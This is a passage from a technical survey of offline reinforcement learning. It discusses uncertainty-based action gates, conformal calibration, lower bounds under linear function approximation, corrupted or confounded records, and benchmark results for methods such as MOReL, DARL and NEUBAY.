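These weights would be hard for an offline agent to compute, because it has the probabilities of its own actions but must estimate how often the new policy will visit each state. Weighting whole episodes avoids that estimate, but each episode's weight is then the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy always takes an action that the logged policy took half the time, a matching ten-step episode has a weight of 2¹⁰, and only about one logged episode in a thousand matches.

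Reweighting also requires the new cases to lie within the support of the calibration data (*KMM-CP*, 2026). This held in the robot experiment, where every transition could appear under both distributions and the largest weight was about 20. The log contains no cases of patients with impaired kidneys receiving the diuretic, so there is nothing to reweight for them.

Where overlap is merely poor, the weighted method can reveal this because it includes the new case's weight in the total and treats that case's error as infinite. With 500 calibration cases of average weight 1 and a 90% target, a new case with a weight above about 56 makes the error limit infinite, which gives the agent a reason to abstain. Capping the weights keeps more of the data in use but loses the guarantee. With a cap of 5, coverage under the strong shift fell to 83.8%.

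Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that a coverage guarantee for a fixed policy no longer holds if the designer uses the calibration results to select the policy. Picking the least cautious candidate that looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate, just as picking the highest estimate did in the five-action bandit.

Their method starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how many times more likely the new policy may be to take any action. It loosens this limit step by step, as long as every limit so far keeps a cautious estimate of the risk within the user's tolerance. The guarantee accounts for this selection. However, the new policy cannot take any action that the safe policy never takes, so the method would reject (0.6, 0.8) in the two-feature example, as a density test does. Its basic setting also assumes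 that the agent's actions do not affect which situations come next.

The error-based threshold works for any new policy, but only if the linear model is correct. Conformal calibration doesn't rely on that assumption, but it covers only cases like those in the log.

### What λ and the units do to a fixed threshold

How strict a threshold is depends on λ and the scale of the features. The score of a vector φ is at most ‖φ‖/√λ, its value when the log is empty. If λ = 1 and no vector is longer than 1, a threshold of 1 therefore accepts every action, even with no data. The theorem of Yin and colleagues sets λ to about one billionth for γ = 0.9, b = 10 and a target suboptimality of 1. A vector of length 1 in an unexplored direction then scores about 32,000, so a threshold of 1 is strict.

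In the toy treatment records, a gate with τ = 0.4 and λ = 1 blocked the drug for a patient with a kidney impairment of 0.5. If the log covers the other features well, raising λ to 4 lowers the score to about 0.25, so a gate with the same τ allows a treatment that nobody has tried.

Changing the units can have the same effect. In the two-drug example, the combination (0.6, 0.8) scored 0.48 once the product of the doses was a feature. Recording both doses in units ten times larger changes them to 0.06 and 0.08 and their product to 0.0048. The score falls to 0.011, and the gate lets the combination through. The units matter most where the log has no data, because in well-covered directions the logged vectors shrink along with the new one and the scores hardly change.

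The error-based threshold partly compensates for this. When the feature shrinks by a factor of 100, its weight has to grow by the same factor to describe the same effect. This raises the limit B on the weights, which in turn raises β. A threshold set at a quantile of the logged scores does not compensate, because no logged vector has a component in the missing direction.

The common practice of dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the log also fails here, because the product is 0 in every record and its standard deviation is therefore 0. The designer has to set the scale from outside knowledge, for example by scaling doses so that the largest safe dose of each drug is 1. She can then choose the smallest component m in an unseen direction that the gate must block. Such a component alone gives a score of m/√λ, so the gate blocks it if λ is below (m/τ)². For m = 0.05 and τ = 0.4,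 λ has to be below about 0.016. A smaller λ increases the logarithmic term in β, but only slowly.

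## Where do the guarantees stop?

The gated agent's bound, 2Hβτ + H·p(τ), holds only if the problem is a linear MDP, the log records it accurately, and nothing changes after deployment. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can be badly wrong about an action that passes the gate, and the uncertainty score won't reflect the error. Even when all three hold, the bound is useless if every good policy leaves the known set.

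### Linear values without a linear MDP

Planners with a simulator, such as Confident MC-LSPI, need only the weaker assumption that every policy's action values are linear in the features. That assumption is not enough for an agent that learns from a log. Suppose a process has two states and a single feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Both states always lead to the second, and every reward is 0, so a weight of 0 represents all values exactly. The log contains unlimited visits to both states in equal numbers, and any gate would accept them.

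A learner starts with a weight w and repeatedly fits a new weight to the discounted value of the next state. That value is 2γw for both states, and least squares turns it into a new weight of 1.2γw. With γ = 0.95, the weight grows by 14% each round and is 700 times its starting value after 50 rounds. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 theorem by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that such divergence can happen even with infinite data. The process is not a linear MDP, because in a linear MDP doubling the feature would double the next-state probabilities, and these must sum to 1 in both states.

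A better algorithm would solve this example easily. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade construct problems on which every algorithm fails. One version has 20 steps and eight features, with four numbered ordinary states and one special state at each step. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's special state, and action 2 leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. From a special state, both actions lead to the next step's special state.

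The log contains the eight ordinary state-action pairs equally often at each step and never contains a special state. The feature vectors of the eight pairs are the eight axes, so the log covers every direction equally well. The special state's vector is half the sum of the four vectors for action 1.

Because values are linear, the special state has twice the value of action 1 in an ordinary state. Action 1 earns no reward before the last step and leads to the next special state, so the special state's value doubles with every step back from the end. Rewards in the special states, which the log never contains, make up the difference. The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step, where each is +1 or −1 with mean r. The return from the first special state is 2²⁰·r, which is 0 if r is 0 and 1 if r is about one millionth. Telling these two cases apart takes about 4²⁰ observations,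 or a trillion. In general, it takes on the order of (d/2)^H.

The gate does not help, because with eight million logged pairs per step, the special state has a score of 0.001, the same as every logged pair. But an error of 0.001 in the value of the last special state doubles at every earlier step and reaches about 500 at the first, unless the agent clips it.

A low score guarantees a small error only if the expected regression target is linear in the features. In a linear MDP, the target is linear for any estimate V̂, and an error in V̂ enters it as an average over next states, so errors add up from step to step. In this construction, an error in V̂ can make the target non-linear, and the regression multiplies the error when it predicts the special state. A linear MDP could not contain that state, because its features are half the sum of the features of four valid pairs, so its next-state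 probabilities would sum to 2.

Wang, Foster and Kakade describe two ways to avoid this problem. One is for the logged data to be close to what the policy does. They measure this at each step by C_h, an upper limit on how much more weight the policy's features put on any direction than the logged features do. Their bound on the squared error grows with the product of these factors. Over 20 steps, the product is about 7 if each factor is 1.1, but about a trillion if each is 4.

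Alternatively, the features can satisfy Bellman completeness, meaning that the expected target is linear whenever V̂ comes from a linear function. Jiang and Xie warn that adding features does not guarantee this, because it also adds more functions V̂ whose targets must be linear.

### Directions that the data erase

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that, in discounted problems with no fixed end, the number of pairs a learner needs in its dataset may grow exponentially with d. This holds even if the learner sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every pair, and an expert has chosen the best possible pairs in advance.

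The reason is that a logged pair does not directly reveal its own value. If φ is the pair's feature vector and φ⁺ is the next one under the policy, the data give the equation

(φ − γφ⁺)ᵀw = r.

The learner therefore gets information about w in the direction φ − γφ⁺, but the data matrix is built from φ alone. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the log contains many copies of (0.90, 0.44), always followed by (1, 0), and of (−0.44, 0.90), always followed by (−0.48, 0). The two logged vectors are perpendicular, so every direction has a low score. But the differences φ − γφ⁺ are (0, 0.44) and (0, 0.90), so both equations constrain only the second weight, and the first could take any value.

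Only vectors that point almost exactly along the missing direction are safe from such cancellation, and the learner doesn't know that direction in advance. In one of Zanette's problems, the agent can take a known return of 1/2 or choose from a continuous range of actions that give zero reward, except possibly in a small region around an unknown direction. With γ = 0.99 and 21 features, a fixed dataset needs more than three trillion pairs to guarantee that it probes that region.

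An online learner needs only 21 trials with exact feedback. It learns the direction from the transition probabilities in the first 20 and tests the region in the last. This difficulty disappears if the problem has a fixed number of steps and the feedback is exact, because the learner can work backwards from the end with d well-chosen pairs per step.

### Too much coverage

In each of these constructions, the log lacks state-action pairs that matter. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove that learning can fail even if the log contains every pair that any policy can reach. In their problem, action 1 gives a known reward and action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states. Only some of the intermediate states are reachable, but the log contains all of them about equally often and doesn't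 mark which ones are reachable.

A reachable state leads either to X, which pays 1 per step, or to Y, which pays nothing. An unreachable state leads to Z or Y. The log never shows what Z pays. The learner has to decide which of two worlds it is in:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
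| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged transitions from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The worlds have identical overall frequencies, so the learner can tell them apart only if it sees the same intermediate states several times. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. If states are continuous measurements that never repeat, no finite log is large enough to tell the worlds apart.

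Two features represent the values of every policy exactly in this problem, and the log contains many examples of both first actions. A linear gate and a density gate would therefore both allow the wrong action. The error comes from the unreachable states in the log. Without them, the learner could estimate the chance of X directly. A hospital could face a similar problem if half its records came from patients it never admits and nobody had labelled those records.

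Even when the data comes from running actual policies, the number of samples must still grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the horizon. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that even under Bellman completeness, a problem with only four candidate value functions can require a number of samples that depends on the number of states if the data covers the best policy but not all others.

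### Why whole episodes help

The lower bound of Foster and colleagues applies to logs of separate transitions. A log of whole episodes also shows what happened later, and Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, prove that this makes the problem solvable. They assume that every policy's values are linear, that a single policy collected the data, and that no policy visits any pair more than C times as often as the log does. Up to logarithms, a number of episodes of order

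C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε²

is then enough for a suboptimality of ε, however many states there are.

Their method uses a result by Weisz and others from 2023. The range of a state is the largest difference that the choice of action can make there, under any later policy. A process with linear values behaves like a linear MDP once the learner skips the states with a low range. To skip a state, it follows the logged policy there and adds the rewards on the way to those of the previous decision. The regression target becomes

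(rewards up to the next state that counts) + V̂(that state),

and its expected value is approximately linear in the features for any V̂. Computing this target requires knowing which transitions followed one another, so separate transitions are not enough.

Both earlier constructions depend on states where the action makes no difference. In Foster and colleagues' problem, the learner can ignore the intermediate states and look at where episodes that began with action 2 ended. A quarter of these episodes reach X in world A, and half do in world B. Decision Points RL uses the same kind of information when it estimates an action's value from the returns that followed it.

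For H = 10 and a target suboptimality of 1, the learner skips states whose range is below roughly 0.008, for a total loss of at most about 0.15. It doesn't know the ranges in advance, so it considers every set of parameters that could describe them. It rejects sets that leave the values of logged state-action pairs too uncertain, then picks the remaining set with the highest estimated return.

Tkachuk and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out this search. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) addresses that problem. The sample size is also large. When C, H and d all equal 10, the formula gives 10¹⁵ episodes for a suboptimality of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

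Whole episodes make up for only some weak assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) proves that estimating a policy's return can take exponentially many episodes when the values of that policy alone are linear. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) reports that whole episodes are enough for this task too if the values of all policies are linear. The theorem of Tkachuk and colleagues also requires the log to cover every policy, so it does not apply to a log with the gaps that a gate is meant to handle.

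### A model that is slightly wrong

Suppose the problem is almost a linear MDP, so that the expected regression target differs from a linear function by at most ε at every pair. Each logged target then contains an extra error b_i of size at most ε, which shifts the prediction at φ by φᵀΛ⁻¹Σ_i φ_i b_i. The squares of the numbers φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i add up to at most u², so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the shift is at most

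ε·√n·u(s,a),

where n is the number of entries in the regression. If the log covers d directions evenly, a vector of length 1 has a score of about √(d/n), and the limit becomes ε√d. A core set gives the same order up to logarithms, because it has roughly d members and the planner accepts scores up to 1.

The error can be that large. Suppose there are 100 features, the logged vectors are split evenly among the 100 axes, and the model error raises every logged reward by 0.01. Each fitted weight is then too high by 0.01. A vector with 0.1 in every position has length 1 and the same score as the logged vectors, but its prediction is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times the model error. More data would lower the score but leave this error unchanged.

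For the gated agent, the earlier proof now gives

V^π − V^π̂ ≤ 2H((β + ε√n)τ + ε) + H·p(τ).

With H = 10, τ = 0.0025 and a log of 160,000 observations in each of ten directions at every step, a model error of 0.01 adds 0.83 to the bound. If the log grows a hundredfold and the threshold τ stays the same, the same error adds 6.5. The designer should therefore lower τ in proportion to 1/√n. Scores fall at the same rate, so this keeps roughly the same actions in the known set.

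A fixed threshold is dangerous because a long log can make a feature look well covered even if it hardly varied. Suppose 60,000 records contain a dose that was always 0.01 above or below its usual level, and the model error was +0.01 when the dose was above and −0.01 when it was below. With λ = 1, a dose of 1 above the usual level has an uncertainty score of 0.38, so a gate with τ = 0.4 allows it even though the prediction is wrong by 0.86.

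The effect of model error also grows with the horizon. Yin and colleagues bound the loss of Confident MC-LSPI by 74ε√d/(1 − γ)² times a logarithmic factor. For d = 10, γ = 0.9 and weight vectors of length at most 10, ε has to be below about 1.4 millionths to bring this bound down to 1. Their second planner, Confident MC-Politex, chooses at random, favouring actions whose estimates have been high over all previous rounds, instead of always taking the action with the highest current estimate. This removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound but requires more simulator queries. Both bounds still include the factor √d, which grows when features are added to reduce ε.

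### When no good policy is covered

If every policy worth comparing with leaves the known set in almost every episode, p(τ) is close to 1, and the bound is at least about H, the largest possible loss. The lower bounds for missing coverage show that no method can avoid this in general. A log may not fully cover any policy. *Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) gives the example of a logged policy that obeyed undocumented restrictions, while the trained policy gives every action some probability. Another example is a process that changes over time and has to run longer than the logged episodes.

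Miyaguchi responds by changing the measure of success. Let J(π | M) be the expected return of policy π in environment M. The worst-case value of π is

J̃(π) = the lowest J(π | M′) over all environments M′ that would produce the same data.

The aim is to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the highest achievable worst-case value. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst environment gives zero reward for every state-action pair that the logged policy can never produce, then moves to a state where the reward is zero forever. A policy that uses only pairs the logged policy can produce therefore keeps its true value. For any other policy, the value in this environment, J̃, is a lower bound on the true value.

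Miyaguchi's algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples and assumes nothing about coverage. It has no threshold to tune, but its candidate functions must be able to represent the values and visit frequencies of the best worst-case policy. If the log covers a truly optimal policy, the true suboptimality is at most the worst-case suboptimality, so the usual kind of guarantee follows.

The gated agent already satisfies a similar guarantee. In the proof of its bound, the term H·p(τ) comes only from comparing π with a version of π that stops when it leaves the known set. If we score every policy as though it stopped at that point, the learned policy falls short of any of them by at most 2Hβτ.

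This guarantee does not cover anything outside the data. Suppose a familiar treatment plan returns 3, and an untried one would return 9 but its first step is not in the log, so its worst-case value is 0. An agent that chooses the familiar plan has no shortfall on the new measure but a true shortfall of 6. Miyaguchi's criterion also allows any outcome at an unlogged pair, so it would treat (0.6, 0.8) in the two-feature example as worthless, whereas the linear gate can use the data on its two components.

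### Falsified and invented records

The score doesn't depend on the rewards, so lucky outcomes can't distort it, but it also can't reveal false rewards. Suppose the two-feature log held 100,000 copies of (1, 0) and 4,000 of (0, 1). With λ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for β gives an error bound of 0.06 at (0, 1). If someone changes the 4,000 rewards at (0, 1) from 0 to 1, fewer than 4% of the records are false, but the prediction there rises from 0 to almost 1. The score and the error bound stay the same.

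Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this weakness is unavoidable. In a linear MDP with d-dimensional features, an adversary who alters a share ρ of the records can force a suboptimality of order dρ, even by changing only rewards. The records for one feature direction may make up only 1/d of the log, so an adversary who alters only those records can falsify a share dρ of them. Robust forms of regression come close to this limit. If the log has gaps, the learner must know ρ in advance to set its penalty, and they prove that no algorithm can then adapt to an unknown ρ.

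*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives less weight to records with high uncertainty scores, so a false record in a direction with little data has less influence on the fit. In a linear MDP, the extra loss from corruption is of order dζ/n, where ζ is the total amount of corruption and n is the number of episodes. This matches the lower bound, but the method again requires ζ as an input.

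A strict gate by itself gives some protection against false rewards. If m rewards are each wrong by at most 1, then by the same algebra as for model error, a prediction shifts by at most √m·u(s,a). With τ = 0.0025, a hundred false rewards can move the prediction for an allowed action by at most 0.025. The designer can allow for this by adding √m to β, but she has to assume a limit m on the number of false rewards.

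The gate offers no such protection against added records, because these change the scores. In the toy treatment records, adding three treated patients with impaired kidneys, real or invented, would be enough to make the gate allow the diuretic. A merger of two databases could also accidentally enter every patient four times, which would cut most scores by about half without adding any information. The designer has to check where the records came from, since the feature vectors do not show it.

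### Familiar features, different consequences

The score only compares a new case with the log, so it can't detect a change in the world that the recorded features don't capture. For example, if a hospital switches to a stronger form of a drug but records it under the same code, the feature vectors look as familiar as before and the gate allows the same actions.

The damage depends on how much the process has changed. Suppose the probability of any set of next states shifts by at most ν and rewards stay the same. The value of a next state lies between 0 and H, so the expected target shifts by at most νH at each step. Every policy's return can then change by up to νH², and the agent's suboptimality can grow by up to twice that. With H = 10 and ν = 1%, the increase is at most 2, which is more than the bound of 1.5 in the earlier example.

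The agent can detect such a change only after deployment, by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of patients it has already treated. In an unchanged linear MDP, its prediction for an allowed action differs from the expected target by at most βτ, which is 0.05 in that example. If targets have a standard deviation of 1, their average over 10,000 independent steps has a standard error of 0.01. An average gap of 0.1 between predictions and targets would therefore be strong evidence that something had changed.

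Hidden variables can cause a similar failure even when the process doesn't change. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, and the records don't say which. Without a drug, 90% of robust patients and 50% of frail ones recover, and the drug lowers both rates by five percentage points. Physicians can see who is frail, and they give the drug to 80% of robust patients but only 20% of frail ones. In the records, 77% of treated patients recover, against 58% of untreated ones, so the drug seems to raise the recovery rate by 19 percentage points when it actually lowers it by five.

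With a million records, both options score about 0.001, and a gate would allow either. The derivation of β assumes that the noise in each outcome has mean zero given the features and the action. That assumption fails here because the noise includes the patient's frailty, which differs on average between treated and untreated patients.

Random assignment removes this bias, because treated and untreated patients then have the same mix of frailty on average. With ordinary records, the designer has to judge how much an unrecorded factor could distort a comparison, and let the agent depart from the physicians' practice only when the estimated gain is larger than that distortion. In this example, she would have to allow for a distortion of 24 percentage points.

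## What do experiments with learned features show?

The linear guarantees assume a feature vector fixed in advance. Nobody knows which features would make values linear for a walking robot or a video game, so designers train neural networks to learn them. A network passes the raw state and action through several layers, and its prediction is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.

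To replace the exact uncertainty score, designers can treat the last layer as φ and apply the same formula to it. They can also train an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Other options are to compute the distance from a new state-action pair to the nearest logged pairs, or to train a density model to estimate how likely the log is to contain the pair.

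### Which guarantees survive?

The proof behind β assumes that the features do not depend on the logged outcomes. A network learns features that fit those outcomes, so the proof does not apply to its last layer. The designer can fix this by training the network on half of the log and computing Λ and the weights from the other half. The bound then holds if the regression targets are linear in the learned features, but training does not ensure that they are.

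Training can also leave out the feature that would have revealed a gap in the data. In the toy treatment records, no patient with impaired kidneys received the drug, so the product of kidney impairment and drug use is always 0, and computing it does not improve a network's fit. If the last layer contains only breathlessness, kidney impairment and drug use, the log covers all three directions. The score for giving the drug to a patient with impaired kidneys then falls towards zero as the log grows, and the gate allows it.

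Bai and colleagues link ensembles to the exact score only in linear MDPs, where they prove that the ensemble's spread estimates the linear penalty. The ridge term keeps a linear model's predictions for unfamiliar actions moderate, but in their experiments the same kind of term was not enough to control a neural network's predictions for those actions.

They therefore add artificial records to the training data. Each combines a logged state with an action that the current policy would take there. Its target is the network's estimate minus a multiple of the ensemble's spread, but never less than 0. In a linear MDP, such records would serve the same purpose as the ridge term. With neural networks, the multiple is a tuning parameter that starts large and shrinks during training, and no theorem establishes how large it has to be.

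For all of these measures, conformal calibration on episodes not used in training still limits how often the gate rejects the logged policy's actions, because the guarantee depends only on the ranks of the scores.

### MOReL on four simulated robots

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL, with a gate based on disagreement among four networks, on four simulated robots that had to learn to move forward. Each robot had five datasets of a million steps each. One came from a partly trained policy, and the other four mixed that policy with noisier versions of it and with random actions.

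| Robot | Datasets on which MOReL did best | MOReL's average returns | Best earlier returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 of 5 | 3,535 to 3,724 | 2,097 to 2,892 |
| Ant | 5 of 5 | 3,008 to 3,693 | 2,602 to 2,839 |
| Walker | 2 of 5 | 2,828 to 4,027 | 2,907 to 3,490 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 of 5 | 5,861 to 6,028 | 6,209 to 6,400 |

MOReL had the highest return in 12 of the 20 cases, and the next best algorithm did so in 5. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged MOReL because the earlier results came from a study that tuned its settings separately for each random seed.

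Kidambi and colleagues also planned in the learned model without the gate. At first this worked about as well as some earlier methods, but after a few hundred rounds of improvement, returns could drop quickly on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, apparently because the planner had begun to exploit errors in the model. With the gate, returns rose almost steadily, even on HalfCheetah, where MOReL never had the highest return.

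The gate did not make up for poor data. When the data came from an untrained random policy, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant.

D4RL scores performance so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOReL averaged 64 over twelve datasets, and the next best method averaged 55. By 2026, leading methods averaged above 80 on datasets with the same names.

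### Does disagreement detect unfamiliar actions?

*DARL* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested several uncertainty measures on a problem simple enough to plot. An agent moves along a line by choosing a step between −1.2 and 1.2. It earns +1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. The log holds 20,000 samples from two policies, one taking steps close to 1 and the other close to −1, so short steps are missing.

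Zhang and colleagues compared three common measures of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of a network switched off and measures how much the results vary, gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere. An ensemble flagged unfamiliar positions but not unfamiliar steps. A variational autoencoder, a type of density model, flagged steps longer than 1.1 in either direction but missed the gap in the middle. They suggest that the autoencoder could not represent a log with two separate clusters.

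The experiments evaluated the measures by distance from the data, which is not the same as prediction error. The agent's next position is its old position plus its step, so a model could correctly predict the effect of a step of 0.5 from steps of 1 and −1. If the ensemble members' predictions of the next position agreed, they may have been right. But the reward switches from −1 to +1 somewhere in the gap, and the log does not show where.

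A second test added random noise to the logged actions of the simulated Hopper. Dropout's uncertainty estimates again hardly changed, and the ensemble failed to detect small amounts of noise. The density model worked on data from a single expert policy but did poorly on data from a mixture of policies.

One proposed measure uses a network with random weights to map each state-action pair to fewer than ten numbers. The score is based on the logarithm of the distance, in this smaller space, to the k-th nearest logged pair. The network stays fixed during training, so the logged pairs keep the same positions in that space, and limits on the network's layers roughly preserve the distances between pairs.

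They also state a theorem that this score estimates the linear penalty in a linear MDP, but the two can rank actions in opposite orders. In the two-feature example, the log holds four copies of (0, 1), so the distance to the nearest logged neighbour is 0 for (0, 1) and 0.63 for (0.6, 0.8). The distance measure behaves like a density test here and rates (0, 1) as better covered. The linear scores are 0.45 for (0, 1) and 0.36 for (0.6, 0.8), so the linear measure rates (0.6, 0.8) as better covered.

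DARL uses the score to discard the most optimistic part of an action's estimated value, and discards more for unfamiliar actions. It matched or beat earlier methods on most D4RL datasets. On Hopper data from a random policy it scored 32, while no earlier method in the comparison scored above 9. Performance depended heavily on the strength of the correction. If it was too weak, the agent overrated unfamiliar actions, and if it was too strong, the agent underrated familiar ones as well.

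### Ellipsoids over action values

An earlier method, SAC-N, trains N networks, called critics, to estimate action values and scores each action by its lowest estimate. This treats all actions as if they could be at their worst at the same time. Suppose one critic's estimates for two actions are 4 and 6, and another's are 6 and 4. SAC-N gives both actions a value of 4, so a coin toss between them also gets 4, although its expected value is 5 under either critic.

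Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the separate minimums with an ellipsoid of plausible values for all actions together. Write μ for the vector of mean estimates in a state, Σ for their covariance matrix and π for the vector of action probabilities. The policy's lowest value over an ellipsoid of radius Υ is

πᵀμ − Υ√(πᵀΣπ).

In the example, the covariance term is zero for the coin toss, so the coin toss has a value of 5. For a policy that always takes the same action, the formula subtracts Υ times the standard deviation of that action's estimates. In the Bayesian version of the linear model, that standard deviation is the uncertainty score u, so the penalty has the same form as PEVI's β·u.

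Training many critics takes a lot of computation, so one version uses a single network with an Epinet. The Epinet is a small additional network that takes the last-layer features and a random vector as input and shifts the estimated action values. Part of it has fixed random weights, which keep the estimates spread out where data are scarce.

The experiments vary how cautious the logged policy was. A cautious factory manager, for instance, replaces machines early, so the log contains little about how old machines perform. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference policy. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the ellipsoid methods scored 97 with 1,000 logged transitions, while SAC-N scored 69. The gap was smaller with 100,000 transitions, where the ellipsoid methods scored 104 to 107 and SAC-N scored 98. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the ellipsoid methods led by at most 3 points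 with 1,000 transitions, and every method reached 100 with 100,000.

In RiverSwim, a small tabular problem, the agent trained on the smallest dataset scored 60 when the ellipsoid covered 90% of the critics but only 55 when it covered all of them. A few outlying critics can apparently make the agent too cautious.

Chenreddy and Delage leave performance guarantees to future work. They also point out that, without additional safeguards, estimates with no spread can satisfy the training objective. An uncertainty measure based on that spread could therefore fall to zero without any new data, so a threshold that caused frequent abstention early in training might later cause none.

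### What a critic chooses when nothing restrains it

In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that an organisation has approved and may no longer change, even though the organisation's goals have changed. They combine this frozen policy with a second policy that reflects the new goals. For each action, they multiply the frozen policy's probability, raised to the power α, by the second policy's probability, raised to the power 1 − α, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The combined policy can therefore never take an action to which the frozen policy gives zero probability.

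One of their diagnostics counts how often an agent picks an action that the frozen policy would almost never take.

| How the agent chooses | Frozen probability below 0.1% | Frozen probability below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 0.19% | 11.84% |
| Highest value according to the critic | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| Frozen policy combined with a learned goal policy | 0.12% | 8.85% |
| Frozen policy combined with a critic-based policy | 4.76% | 34.84% |

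The agent that simply followed the critic left the frozen policy's range in 99.86% of cases. The critic gave the agent's choices an average value of 0.033, compared with 0.013 for the logged actions. We would expect this from the five-action bandit, but the table does not show how good the chosen actions were. The table also measures departures from a trained policy rather than gaps in the log. A log from several policies may contain plenty of data on an action that the frozen policy avoids.

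In simulator tests, following a critic could lower scores even when the agent only shifted the frozen policy's action slightly towards higher critic values, rather than taking the action with the highest value. Over 12 combinations of dataset and goal, this method beat the frozen policy in 3 and scored more than 100 points below it in 7.

Staying close to an approved policy does not guarantee a good result either. On one Walker dataset with expert data, the frozen policy earned 4,920 when the goal was speed. Combining it with the goal policy at α = 0.9 reduced this to 78, because the episodes ended early. A walking robot can fall after a few slightly wrong steps, even if each step is close to what the policy would have done.

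### The case against caution

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalties for unfamiliar actions can prevent an agent from finding something better. Its simplest example is a bandit with two actions and 100 rounds. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The log contains only action 0, so the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ about ten times as much for action 1 as for action 0.

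With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks action 0 and collects about 50. A Bayesian agent treats each model in the ensemble as a possible environment and maximises its average return across them. It also bases its actions on what has happened since deployment, so it can try action 1 and keep choosing it if the reward is high.

Suppose an agent tries action 1 ten times and keeps using it only if it gives a reward more than five times. The agent collects about 90 rewards if action 1 gives a reward 90% of the time. If that rate is 10%, it collects about 46, which is 4 fewer than the cautious agent.

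The loss stays small only if the agent has many rounds, gets quick feedback and can recover from its mistakes. A patient with one chance at a treatment cannot give the agent ten trials. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

NEUBAY, an algorithm for larger problems, trains 100 models of the environment and uses one of them for each imagined episode. It applies no penalty for uncertainty, but it still stops an imagined episode when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logged data. MOReL assigns the lowest possible reward from such a point on, whereas NEUBAY uses the critic's estimate of the remaining return.

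Long imagined episodes are important because they reduce the weight of the critic's estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. The rest comes from rewards that the model predicts, which Ni and colleagues found to be less inflated than the critic's estimates.

NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets it was tested on, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. The best cautious methods still had higher averages over groups of datasets, with 83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks and 73.3 against 64.7 on NeoRL, a similar collection with narrower data. On mazes that an ant-like robot has to cross, NEUBAY averaged 28.8 and the best cautious model-based method averaged 64.9.

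NEUBAY's results varied with the kind of dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The next table shows how its average score changed when Ni and colleagues altered one part of it.

| Version of NEUBAY | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
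|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| With a small penalty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| With a large penalty (5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Cut-off at the 99th percentile of logged disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Cut-off at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 |

A stricter cut-off lowered scores far more than a small penalty did. The stricter cut-off shortened the imagined episodes, so the agent relied more on a critic that greatly overestimated returns. An agent with a strict gate therefore needs a realistic estimate of what happens after a refusal. The lower scores are not evidence against a gate that assigns refusals a low or well-measured value.

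The last row weakens the analogy with the bandit, where memory explained the whole advantage. On D4RL, memory added about 4 points, and on NeoRL the agent did slightly better without it. The benchmark results are therefore mainly evidence that long imagined episodes help, and only weak evidence that agents benefit from trying unfamiliar actions after deployment.

A penalty also helped considerably on some datasets, raising the score from 54 to 106 on a medium-quality Hopper dataset. But each dataset that benefited needed a different penalty. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's main settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They note that this is common practice in the field, but a hospital could not choose settings this way.

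### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

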